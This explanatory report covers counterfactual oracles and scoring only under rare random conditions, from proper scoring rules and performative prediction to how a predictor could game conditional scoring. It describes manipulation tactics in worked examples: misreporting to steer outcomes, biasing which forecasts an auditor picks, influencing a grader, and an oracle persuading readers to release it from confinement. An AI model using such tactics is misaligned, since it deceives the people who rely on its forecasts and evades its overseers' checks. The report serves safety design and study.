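# Manipulation incentives in AI predictors that are scored only under rare random conditions

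## What does it mean to score a predictor only when a random condition occurs?

A predictor is a person, market or AI system that makes forecasts and earns rewards based on how well they match what happens. Usually, every forecast is scored. Under conditional scoring, a forecast is scored only if a particular event occurs. Otherwise it earns nothing, however accurate it was. Researchers have proposed such schemes for AI because people act on forecasts. If a system is rewarded for forecasts that people have read, it can sometimes earn more by changing what those people do than by describing the world accurately.

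Suppose an investment firm asks an AI system how likely each of many companies is to make more than $10 million in profit this year. After each answer, a computer draws a number from 1 to 100. On 99 of those numbers, the firm reads and uses the answer, and the system gets no reward. On the remaining number, the computer hides the answer so that nobody reads it, waits for the company's accounts, and rewards the system for how close its answer came. The system answers before the draw, so it cannot give one answer when the firm will read it and another when it will be scored. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed this design, calling it a "counterfactual oracle" and the rare event in which the computer hides the answer an "erasure".

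The hope is that such a system reports its honest estimate and gains nothing by influencing anyone. The basis for this hope is easier to understand by starting with the simpler case in which every forecast is scored.

### Proper scoring rules

The problem first arose in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were "playing the system", finding it easier to work out which forecast would score well than what the weather would be. Brier wanted a way to check forecasts that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way", and proposed a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome.

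The quadratic rule, written as a reward instead of a penalty, is −(*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the reported probability that the company's profit exceeds $10 million, and *x* is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and any other scores less. Suppose the system believes the chance is 70%. The table shows its expected reward for four different reports under this rule and under one that looks just as reasonable, the negative distance −|*p* − *x*|.

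| Report | Expected reward, quadratic rule | Expected reward, plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

Under the quadratic rule the honest report does best. Under the plain distance the system should claim certainty, even though it is only 70% sure. A little algebra shows that the quadratic result does not depend on the number 70. If the system believes the probability is *q*, its expected reward for reporting *p* is

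−(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. The second is the penalty due to the event's uncertainty, which no report can reduce if *q* is fixed.

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the standard general treatment in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The quadratic rule also works for quantities. If the firm asks for the profit in dollars, the best answer is the average of the possible profits, weighted by their probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules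 for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that some authors treat the score as a reward, while most recent ones treat it as a penalty. In this report, a higher score is better.

Developers already train AI forecasters this way. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that searches the news and states probabilities. The reward was Brier's score on 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket. The model's average penalty on later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. A survey by Xu et al. (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describes several other systems that use the same kind of reward, including a fairly small model that matched the reported accuracy of much larger ones.

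All of this assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. Training on past events easily satisfies this assumption, because the events in *AlphaBet* were already settled when the model made its practice forecasts. A forecast that people read before the outcome is settled may affect it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI whose stock price predictions lead investors to buy or sell. In the formula above, *q* then depends on *p*, so the predictor can influence the term that no report could reduce when *q* was fixed.

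### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast predicts an outcome assuming that some condition occurs or some action is taken. The forecasting site Metaculus publishes these forecasts in pairs. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion in market value. Forecasters put the chance at 56% if the rival search engine Bing reached 5% of the market by March 2024, and at 44% if it did not. Metaculus scores the forecast whose assumption comes true and drops the other.

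The scoring condition, written E, is the event that must occur for a forecast to be scored. In the Metaculus pair, E for the first forecast is that Bing reaches 5%. In the investment firm's case, E is drawing the one number in a hundred for which the answer is hidden.

Betting markets get the same effect by cancelling bets when the condition doesn't occur. To learn whether re-electing President Clinton would make war more likely, Hanson (1996), in *Policy Markets*, suggested letting people bet on war and cancelling the bets if Clinton lost. Bettors would get their money back if Clinton lost, so they could ignore that case when deciding what odds to accept, and the odds would settle at the probability of war given a Clinton victory. Hanson also described a version without refunds, in which one asset pays $1 if Clinton wins and war follows, and another pays $1 if Clinton wins, whether or not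 war follows. If the first sells for 6 cents and the second for 60 cents, the implied probability of war given a Clinton victory is 6/60, or 10%.

If a forecaster scores zero whenever E doesn't happen, it can leave the futures without E out of its calculation, as long as it cannot affect whether E happens. A refund when E doesn't happen has the same effect for a bettor.

### A lottery, or a choice of action

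How far a forecaster can affect E depends on where E comes from, and two arrangements matter here.

One kind of condition is a lottery whose outcome doesn't depend on the report. Examples are the firm's hidden answers and random audits, in which the firm reads every answer and an auditor later picks one in a hundred at random to check. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) points out that an erasure amounts to picking that question at random as a training example. Dai quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's point that the choice must come after the system has answered, and that the system must not be able to predict it.

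In the other arrangement, called a decision market, E occurs when a particular action is taken, and the reports help to choose the action. The organiser opens a separate market for each available action, compares the prices, acts, and cancels all bets on the actions not taken. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a project manager who has to hire one of two developers, A or B. One market estimates the chance that A would finish the project on time if hired, the other does the same for B, and the manager hires the developer with the higher estimate. A forecast about A counts only if A gets the job, which depends largely on the forecasts themselves.

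The two arrangements developed separately. Hanson, an economist, recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026) that decision markets combined the older ideas that speculative markets pool information well and that information is most valuable when it bears on a particular decision. Armstrong and O'Rourke came from AI safety, where researchers had been asking how to get useful answers from a powerful system that can only answer questions but might still manipulate its readers.

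### Two ways for a report to pay

One expression covers both arrangements. Let *r* be the report, and let the reward be zero whenever E fails. Then

expected reward = P(E | *r*) × (expected score given E and *r*).

P(E | *r*) is the chance that the forecast is scored, given the predictor's report *r*. It multiplies the expected score derived earlier, which here covers only the futures in which E occurs. If *r* affects neither the chance of E nor the outcome, then P(E | *r*) is a constant, and multiplying a score by a positive constant does not change which report is best. The best report is therefore the same whether the forecast is scored every time or one time in a hundred. With a proper scoring rule, that report is the honest conditional forecast.

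The expression also shows two ways honesty can fail. A predictor may steer the condition by choosing a report because it changes P(E | *r*). It may also steer the outcome by choosing a report because, once E has occurred, the report changes the event being forecast or the record someone will use to judge the forecast.

Chen and colleagues' example of a project manager choosing between two developers shows how an expert can profit by influencing which one is hired. The market puts A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and B's at 80%. An expert who will trade last believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. Each trader earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast, so the expert can profit by correcting the forecast for A but not the one for B. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and cancels the market on A, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead reports 70%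 for A but lowers B to 65%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert can expect to earn (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 under the quadratic rule. The expert loses nothing by lying about B, because the manager cancels that market. With several actions, the expected score is the sum, over actions, of the chance that the manager takes each action times the expected score if the manager does. The expert's lie shifts probability towards the action with the higher expected score.

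This expert changed who got the job, and therefore which forecast was scored, but didn't change A's chance of finishing on time if hired. That chance was 70% throughout, and so was the expert's report about A.

A predictor can benefit from steering the outcome even when the lottery is perfectly fair. Suppose the investment firm uses random audits instead of hidden answers, so that lenders and customers hear every forecast before the auditor draws lots. Suppose also that the chance of a profit above $10 million is 0.2 + 0.6*p*, where *p* is the forecast they hear, because optimistic forecasts attract business and pessimistic ones drive it away. A forecast of 50% is then exactly right, and its expected score is −0.25. A forecast of 100% raises the true chance to only 80%, so it is wrong by 20 points, but its expected score is −0.20 because making the result less uncertain gains more than misreporting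 loses. A forecast of 0% lowers the true chance to 20% and does equally well. The predictor has no stake in whether the company prospers or fails, only in how predictable the result is. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule prevents cases of this kind.

So a lottery protects P(E | *r*), but the outcome needs separate protection. The counterfactual oracle provides this by hiding the answer, so that nobody has read it in the cases that are scored. Dai states the same requirement in machine learning terms, where the system's answer must have no causal influence on the label (the recorded outcome used for training).

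Under conditional scoring, adding a constant to every score can change a predictor's best report, which it normally does not. Under the quadratic rule above, every imperfect forecast earns less than zero and an unscored forecast earns exactly zero, so a predictor that can influence E has an incentive to avoid being scored. Suppose the honest report is 50%, with an expected score of −0.25 and a 1% chance of being scored, for an expected reward of −0.0025. If reporting 80% would halve that chance without affecting the outcome, its expected reward would be 0.005 × −0.34 = −0.0017, which is better. Adding 1 to every score reverses the preference, because the honest report's expected reward becomes 0.0075 and the dishonest report's becomes 0.0033. If E is a true lottery, which the predictor cannot influence, the constant makes no difference to the best report.

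### The assumption about the predictor

These arguments assume that the predictor gives the report that maximises its expected score. Chen and colleagues assume this of their traders, who are also indifferent to risk. Oesterheld and colleagues also assume that the forecaster knows how its report will affect the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the strongest assumption, that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent. They are deliberately pessimistic because they think a design that is safe in the hardest case will be safe in easier ones. They also need the AI's goal to be narrow. In Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a call for good questions to put to such systems, the AI must care only about its reward for the current question, since otherwise it might use today's answer to make tomorrow's question easier.

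It is a reasonable first guess that a human trader with money at stake will try to maximise their score, but this is less obvious for an AI system. Training adjusts a network towards answers that have scored well. It is an empirical question whether the trained network then chooses answers in order to score well, including through the answers' effects on people, and the mathematics of scoring rules does not settle it.

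## How does scoring only unread forecasts remove the incentive to influence the outcome?

A forecast that people read can change what they do, and so change the outcome. Researchers call this performative prediction. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not succeed because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy.

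The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, that a public prediction can still come true if the forecaster allows for its effect. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which may change events, from private ones, which don't. A forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point. A square graph, with the forecast from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting probability from 0 to 1 up the side, shows why a fixed point usually exists. Forecast and result are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, and any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch that diagonal.

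If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, some public forecast is accurate. But a predictor scored with a proper scoring rule usually gets a higher score by reporting a different forecast.

### When the accurate forecast is not the best one

Suppose an AI system publishes the chance that a new product will meet its sales target. Shops order more of a product they expect to sell, so announcing *p* makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The fixed point is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The table shows the expected quadratic penalty (the negative of the quadratic score) for several reports, split into the part due to misreporting and the part due to the event's uncertainty.

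| Forecast | True probability once people read it | Penalty for misreporting | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 (fixed point) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total penalty is 0.30 − 0.10*p*, so raising the forecast always lowers it, and the best report is 1.0. The system then forecasts 100% for an event that has an 80% chance. Misreporting adds 0.04 to the penalty, but the more predictable outcome removes 0.08. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing a penalty learning, which means fitting predictions to the world as it is, and steering, which means changing the world so that it is easier to predict.

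Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, solved a whole family of such cases. Let *c* be the fixed point and *a* the strength of the forecast's influence, so that a forecast *p* makes the true probability *ap* + (1 − *a*)*c*. In the example *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.6. If *a* is below one half, the best report under the quadratic rule is

*c* + *a*(2*c* − 1)/(2 − 4*a*),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. The predictor therefore overstates probabilities above one half and understates those below it. With a fixed point of 0.6, the best report is about 0.61 when *a* is 0.1 and 0.8 when *a* is 0.4. Once *a* reaches one half, claiming certainty is best.

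Chan also considered audits that fine the forecaster more heavily the further its report is from the truth. Larger fines bring the forecaster's best report closer to the truth, but the two match only in special cases, such as a fixed point of exactly one half. The fine grows with the square of the lie's size, while the gain from steering grows in direct proportion to it, so the gain from a small enough lie exceeds the fine.

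### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is a general problem with proper scoring rules. Their argument is easiest to follow for an event that either happens or doesn't. Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of a forecast *p* that is exactly right. For the quadratic rule, *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest at 50% and highest at certainty. Every strictly proper rule gives a bowl-shaped *G*. If announcing *p* makes the true probability *f*(*p*), the expected score is

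*G*(*p*) + *G*′(*p*)(*f*(*p*) − *p*),

and a small increase in *p* changes it at the rate

*G*″(*p*)(*f*(*p*) − *p*) + *G*′(*p*)*f*′(*p*).

At a fixed point, *f*(*p*) − *p* is zero, which leaves *G*′(*p*)*f*′(*p*). This term is zero only if the outcome doesn't respond to small changes in the forecast or *G* is at its minimum at *p*. Otherwise the predictor gains by moving away from the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response *f* is picked at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. They also show that every strictly proper rule fails in some cases where *f* dampens changes in the forecast and has only one fixed point.

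Setting the rate of change to zero gives the size of the error. At the best report,

|*p* − *f*(*p*)| ≤ |*f*′(*p*)| × |*G*′(*p*)| / *G*″(*p*).

The factor |*f*′(*p*)| is the predictor's influence, or how far the true probability moves when the forecast moves. |*G*′(*p*)| measures how much an accurate forecast's score rises when the world becomes slightly more predictable, which is the reward for steering the outcome. *G*″(*p*) measures the penalty for a small misreport. For the quadratic rule, the bound simplifies to the influence times the distance between the report and one half. In the product example, the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual error is 0.2.

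A forecast's distance from the fixed point can be larger than its error. If the influence is never more than *L*, and *L* is below 1, the distance is at most the error bound above divided by 1 − *L*. As *L* approaches 1, this limit becomes too large to be useful. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a world whose only fixed point is 0.8, but in which a forecast near 0 brings the true probability close to the forecast. Because the score favours near-certainty, the predictor reports a figure near 0. That forecast is nearly accurate, but the predictor has chosen a very different future from the one a forecast of 0.8 would produce.

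For events with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. If *G*(*p*) = *e*^(*Kp*) for some large number *K*, then *G*′/*G*″ is 1/*K* everywhere, so the error is at most the influence divided by *K*. In the product example with *K* = 50, the best report is 0.62 and the resulting true probability is 0.61.

The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting depends heavily on the true probability. With *K* = 50, the penalty for an error of a given size is about 4,000 times as large at two-thirds as at one half. An AI system trained on such a score might learn to forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees small errors has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

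With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. If profits may fall, hold steady or rise, a forecast is a point in a triangle instead of a point on a line, and the triangle has contours along which accurate forecasts earn the same score. The penalty for misreporting a little way along a contour depends on how sharply the contour bends. Some contour near the middle of the triangle must have a fairly long stretch that bends only gently, so misreporting along it lowers the score very little. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a world in which moving the forecast along that stretch pushes the real probabilities towards ones that earn a higher score. Their construction works against any proper rule, and the remaining error is at least proportional to the predictor's influence when that influence is small.

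They also ran simulations to see how large the errors tend to be. With two outcomes and a linear response, the worst errors matched the theoretical bounds for influences up to one half, and the logarithmic rule's maximum error was less than half the quadratic rule's. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear responses, of which 948 finished within the time limit, and scored the forecasts with the quadratic rule. The distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, which is roughly the result of moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases it was above 0.138. The size of the error correlated more strongly with how far the fixed point was from equal probabilities (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31). Because these were random toy worlds, the averages are weak evidence about any real market, but they show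 that large errors can occur without a contrived example.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij later proved a related impossibility result for conditional forecasts in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). Even when forecasts affect the outcome only by changing which condition occurs, no ordinary scoring rule gives the forecaster a reason to be accurate under every form this influence might take.

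### Accurate forecasts can still be harmful

A predictor that reports a fixed point could still influence the outcome, because there may be several fixed points to choose from. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely, and the forecast is accurate at 10%, 60% and 90%. The exponential rule above gives higher scores to higher accurate forecasts, so it would favour 90%. The predictor would be close to honest, but it would also have helped to cause a bank run. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved more generally that there is always an efficient way to predict social events accurately, whatever effect the predictions have, but also showed that these predictions are often undesirable.

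There may also be no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues describe officials who introduce social distancing only if the forecast chance of a Covid surge is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the surge, which is otherwise certain. No public forecast can be accurate, because a forecast above 50% leads officials to prevent the surge and any lower forecast, or one of exactly 50%, leads them to let it happen.

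### How the counterfactual oracle works

The counterfactual oracle avoids these problems by scoring only private predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke give it the reward

*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*).

*F* is the quantity someone wants to know, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a proper scoring rule. *I*_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't. When there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down before reading the answer.

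The order of events matters because Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that some possible answer would persuade its readers to release the AI from its confinement, and that release would bring the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would choose that answer, but a counterfactual oracle gains nothing from it, because its episode ends with zero reward before anyone reads the answer. Shutting down every oracle before anyone read its answer would be just as safe, but the oracle would then have no reason to give a useful answer. Occasionally erasing an answer and scoring it gives the oracle that reason.

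Because an unscored answer earns exactly zero, the expected reward for an answer *o* is again the chance of being scored times the expected score:

P(E | *o*) × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | E, *o*].

The first assumption is that the answer does not affect the lottery. The first factor is then a constant, *ε*, which is 0.01 in the investment firm's case.

The next assumption is that a hidden answer has no effect on *F* or on the record of *F* that the automatic system uses. Armstrong (2019) states this condition formally in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*: given the same history and an erasure, each possible outcome must have the same probability whatever the oracle predicted. The expected score is then E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | E], which the answer can affect only through how well it matches the outcome, not by changing the outcome.

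The last step uses the scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke take *S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*), where *g* is any smooth function that curves upwards. Choosing *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives the quadratic rule, apart from a term in *F*² that the oracle can't influence. Write *m* for E(*F* | E), the average value of *F* when an erasure occurs. The expected reward is

*ε* × [*g*(*o*) + (*m* − *o*)*g*′(*o*)],

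and its slope is *ε*(*m* − *o*)*g*″(*o*). The slope is positive when the answer is below *m* and negative when it is above, so the best answer is *m*. The erasure probability makes the slope steeper or gentler but doesn't change where it crosses zero.

For the product forecast, suppose the chance of meeting the sales target is 50% when nobody sees a forecast. If the forecast is erased before anyone reads it, the expected penalty for reporting a probability *p* is (*p* − 0.5)² + 0.25, which is 0.25 for a report of 0.5 and 0.50 for a report of 1.0. Reporting 1.0 was best when people read the forecast, but now it doubles the expected penalty because the shops never see the forecast and don't order extra stock.

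Both assumptions can fail, for example if the oracle can predict the lottery or if a hidden answer leaks. To interpret the answer, we also need the lottery to be unrelated to whatever else affects *F*. If staff mostly hid answers in quiet weeks, the oracle would still honestly report *m*, but *m* would be an average mostly over quiet weeks.

Armstrong's 2019 post adds that the design can work without a reward, using a system that predicts the next item in a sequence. In training, the operators add a special marker to the sequence after each erasure. To get a counterfactual forecast, they ask for the most likely next observation given the history so far followed by that marker. They can also ask for a forecast without the marker. The difference between the two forecasts is an estimate of how much the outcome could change if someone reads the forecast.

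### The company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies, numbered *i* = 1 to 26. If nobody reads the forecast, company *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*, which ranges from 25 down to 0. If people do read it, customers and investors respond, and the profit becomes 0.7 times the unread profit plus 0.6 times the forecast. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input was the company's identity, and it learned only from erasures, when nobody read its forecast.

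The researchers plotted two error curves against the number of erasures. The average squared error fell to zero when nobody read the forecast, but not when people read it, however long training continued. The profit formula gives the error that a perfectly trained network would still have for read forecasts. Such a network forecasts the unread profit exactly, and the read profit is then 1.3 times that forecast. If questions are spread evenly over the companies, the average squared error is about 19, or a typical miss of more than 4 units of profit.

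Company 20, for example, makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads the forecast. The trained oracle forecasts 6, which is exactly right during an erasure. When people read the forecast, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. A forecast of 7.8 would still be too low, because announcing it raises the profit to 8.88. The only forecast that comes true after people read it is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle never approaches 10.5, because none of its training examples include a profit that a forecast has influenced.

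The experiment shows how much outcomes can differ depending on whether people read the forecast. It does not test whether the design prevents manipulation, because a predictor has nothing to gain from manipulation here. The companies' profits follow a fixed formula with no randomness, so a predictor scored on forecasts that people read could get a perfect score by announcing 10.5. In the product example, dishonesty improved the predictor's score because it made an uncertain event more predictable.

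### An honest answer about a different world

A counterfactual oracle gives an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody read it, but that condition is false by the time anyone can use the forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, considers this a basic flaw, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answer.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would all come true if announced, although the 80% one is precarious. In Heitzig's numerical version, the chance is 40% if the oracle gives no answer, so a counterfactual oracle would honestly report 40%. But once the founder and investors read that, they would lose some confidence and the chance would drop to 31%, so the report would be wrong and would have hurt the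 founder's prospects. Announcing 31% would then lower the chance to about 23%, and repeated announcements would bring it down towards 10%.

Armstrong's post argues the opposite. A counterfactual forecast has a clear meaning, which is what would have happened if nobody had seen it. A forecast that has to come true after publication is much harder to interpret, because its readers don't know where the fixed points are unless they already understand how the world would react. The startup has three fixed points, and something has to choose between them. Heitzig worries that a capable system could use that choice to bring about outcomes it favours. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the choice to explicit rules that people can audit. The counterfactual oracle doesn't have to make this choice, because its best answer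 is a single number.

Heitzig's objection limits what the answer is good for, but it doesn't affect the argument about incentives. A counterfactual oracle's forecast is a poor guide to what will happen after publication unless publication has little effect. But it can be the right forecast for someone who wants a baseline of what would happen if nobody read it. In the earlier example, officials introduce distancing only if a forecast warns of a Covid surge. When the forecast is hidden, they do nothing and the surge comes, so the oracle forecasts a surge. When the officials read that forecast, they act and there is no surge. The forecast doesn't come true, but it correctly describes what would have happened if they had done nothing.

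### Which questions the design can answer

After an erasure, an automatic system must be able to look up the answer to the question from a source chosen in advance, as it could with a stock price in three months' time. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the answers people read can only be as good as the scoring of the unread ones. If the system records the wrong thing, the oracle learns to forecast that instead.

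When a question is about the effect of an action, the forecast depends on whether that action is taken after an erasure, when the answer is hidden. Suppose a hospital asks whether a new treatment will cure a patient. The oracle's best answer is the chance of recovery given an erasure. Say that 80% of patients recover with the treatment and 50% without it. If the hospital always gives the treatment after an erasure, the oracle reports 80%. If it never does, the oracle reports 50%, which is honest but doesn't answer the question about the treatment. If it treats a randomly chosen quarter of patients, the oracle reports 57.5%. The hospital therefore has to commit in advance to giving the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, and then give it without seeing the forecast.

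After an erasure, the hospital or firm must also avoid putting the same question to a second oracle. Suppose the investment firm does this for company 20. The second oracle forecasts 6, the public almost always reads that forecast, and the profit becomes 7.8. If the first oracle predicts this, its best answer is about 7.8 instead of 6, because the outcome still depends on a forecast that people read, even though its own was hidden. If the firm always has another oracle to ask, the first oracle's best answer moves towards 10.5, the fixed point that the design was meant to avoid.

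Within these limits, the oracle can answer many questions at once if a single erasure hides all the answers and the reward is the sum of their scores. With a suitable scoring rule, it can also pick the most likely of several possibilities and state its probability. Under the plain quadratic penalty, the oracle could name something absurd, give it a probability of zero and get a perfect score. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by using a *g* in their formula that increases as well as curves upwards. With *g*(*o*) = *o*², correctly giving a possibility a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average, while correctly giving another a 30% chance earns 0.09. The oracle therefore does best by naming the most likely possibility and giving its true probability.

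Some answers remain correct after people read them, even when the numbers change. In the company experiment, publishing the oracle's forecasts for all 26 companies raises every profit by 30%, so the company that would have earned the most if nobody had read them still earns the most. An investor can therefore use the forecasts to identify the most profitable company, but not to learn how much a company will earn. The oracle's forecast for company 20 is 6, but the company earns 7.8 once the forecasts are published.

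## How could a predictor influence whether it is scored, or how the scored outcome turns out?

The counterfactual oracle works only if its answer cannot affect the coin toss that decides whether people will read it, and a hidden answer cannot affect the outcome. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) draws the design as a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. No arrow leads to the reward if people will read the answer, and no arrow leads from the answer to the world if nobody will. Most failures of the design come from a real influence that the diagram omits, either from the answer to the coin toss or from the hidden answer to the world.

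### When the answer affects the draw

Suppose the investment firm asks an auditor to pick one forecast in a hundred at random for scoring, but the auditor tends to pick surprising ones. The predictor can then raise its chance of being scored by making a surprising forecast, or lower it by making a bland one. This example assumes that the forecasts don't affect the companies, so the predictor can influence whether it is scored but not how the outcome turns out.

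Take an event with an 11% chance. Under the quadratic rule an honest report has an expected loss of about 0.1, and a report that is wrong by *d* has an expected loss of 0.1 + *d*². The firm pays *c* minus the loss when the auditor picks the forecast, and nothing otherwise. The expected reward is

P(E | *r*) × (*c* − 0.1 − *d*²).

The value of *c* doesn't affect the best report under a fair lottery, but it matters a great deal once the report can change the first factor.

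| Reward if scored | Expected reward for honesty | Change in the chance of a score that helps the predictor | Error at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − loss | 0.009 | from 1% to 2% | 0.67 |
| 0 − loss | −0.001 | from 1% to 0.5% | 0.32 |
| 0.1 − loss | 0 | none | none |

In the first row, an error of 0.67 cuts the reward for each scored forecast from 0.9 to 0.45, and doubling the number of scored forecasts exactly offsets this. If reporting 78% for an event with an 11% chance doubled the predictor's chance of being scored, it would be no worse off, and any smaller misreport with the same effect would leave it better off. In the second row, the predictor gains by avoiding the auditor, even if that requires reporting almost 43%.

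Even a small influence matters, because the penalty for a lie grows with the square of its size. With *c* = 1, raising the chance of a score from 1% to 1.01% would justify an error of up to 9 percentage points.

The predictor has an incentive to influence how often the auditor picks it unless *c* equals the honest loss. In that case, an honest forecast earns zero on average whether or not it is scored, and a dishonest one earns less than zero on average if the auditor picks it. But the honest loss is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability the firm is asking about, so the firm would need to know *q* already to set *c* correctly. A *c* of 0.1 is correct for events with a probability of about 11% or 89%. If *c* is 0.1 and the event has an even chance, the honest loss is 0.25, and the predictor would accept a forecast error of up to 0.39 to halve its chance of being scored.

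The firm can't take the missing number from the report either. If it sets *c* to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the reported probability, it rewards the predictor for claiming to be unsure. The best report for the 11% event is then 31%, even under a fair lottery. Compensating the predictor for unscored forecasts has the same problem, because the right amount is the score the predictor would have expected to receive.

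Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, discuss this problem for agents in general. They call an event "unriggable" if nothing an agent does can change its probability, and point out that an agent whose reward depends on a riggable event has a motive to rig it. In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Staff check 1% of customers at random and penalise the robot for mistakes. If the robot only had to avoid penalties, it would give wristbands to the people who look old enough. With the drink rewards, it gives them to everyone, because the rewards from extra sales outweigh an occasional penalty.

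One proposed repair makes the drinks reward depend on the random check instead of the wristband. The robot gains reward if it serves a customer whom the staff checked and found to be old enough, and loses reward if they found the customer too young. Since the robot can't influence whom the staff check, it goes back to judging ages as well as it can. This repair is a form of rare random scoring, so it works only if the check is random.

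For an oracle, the equivalent fix is a better random draw, though Christiano doubts, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, that researchers would ever really need a cryptographically secure generator. A predictor that can foresee the draw but not change it has no incentive either to lie or to be honest in the unscored cases, which are the ones whose answers people read. A predictor that can influence the draw has the incentives in the table. If a computer bases its draw on the exact time at which the answer arrives, the predictor may be able to both foresee and influence the draw by choosing when to answer. The firm can avoid this by locking the answer away before drawing from a physical source of randomness, or by drawing a number in advance and sealing it until the answer is in.

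*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version of the oracle in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to work out its answer. The system therefore has no real lottery to influence, but there are also no real erasures to check its answers against, so more depends on the quality of the model.

### When a hidden answer reaches the grader or leaks out

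Even if a predictor can't influence the lottery, it might still influence the second factor, its expected score once E has occurred. When its answer is hidden, the most direct way to improve that score is to influence whoever or whatever records the outcome. Human traders have a similar incentive when a contract's payout depends on a price they can move.

Suppose that one in five companies' accounts are ambiguous, and that a grader who has seen the forecast settles those cases by ruling "yes" with a probability equal to the forecast. If the true chance is 70%, the recorded chance is now 0.56 + 0.2*p*, and the best report is about 77%. The forecast now affects its own recorded outcome, even though the public hasn't seen it. This violates the assumption that the record is independent of the forecast. The fix is for the grader, who may still see the question, to rule before seeing the forecast.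 *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* recommends keeping the predictor's answer in a protected system until it is time to compute the score, and then using only a simple measure of distance to compute it.

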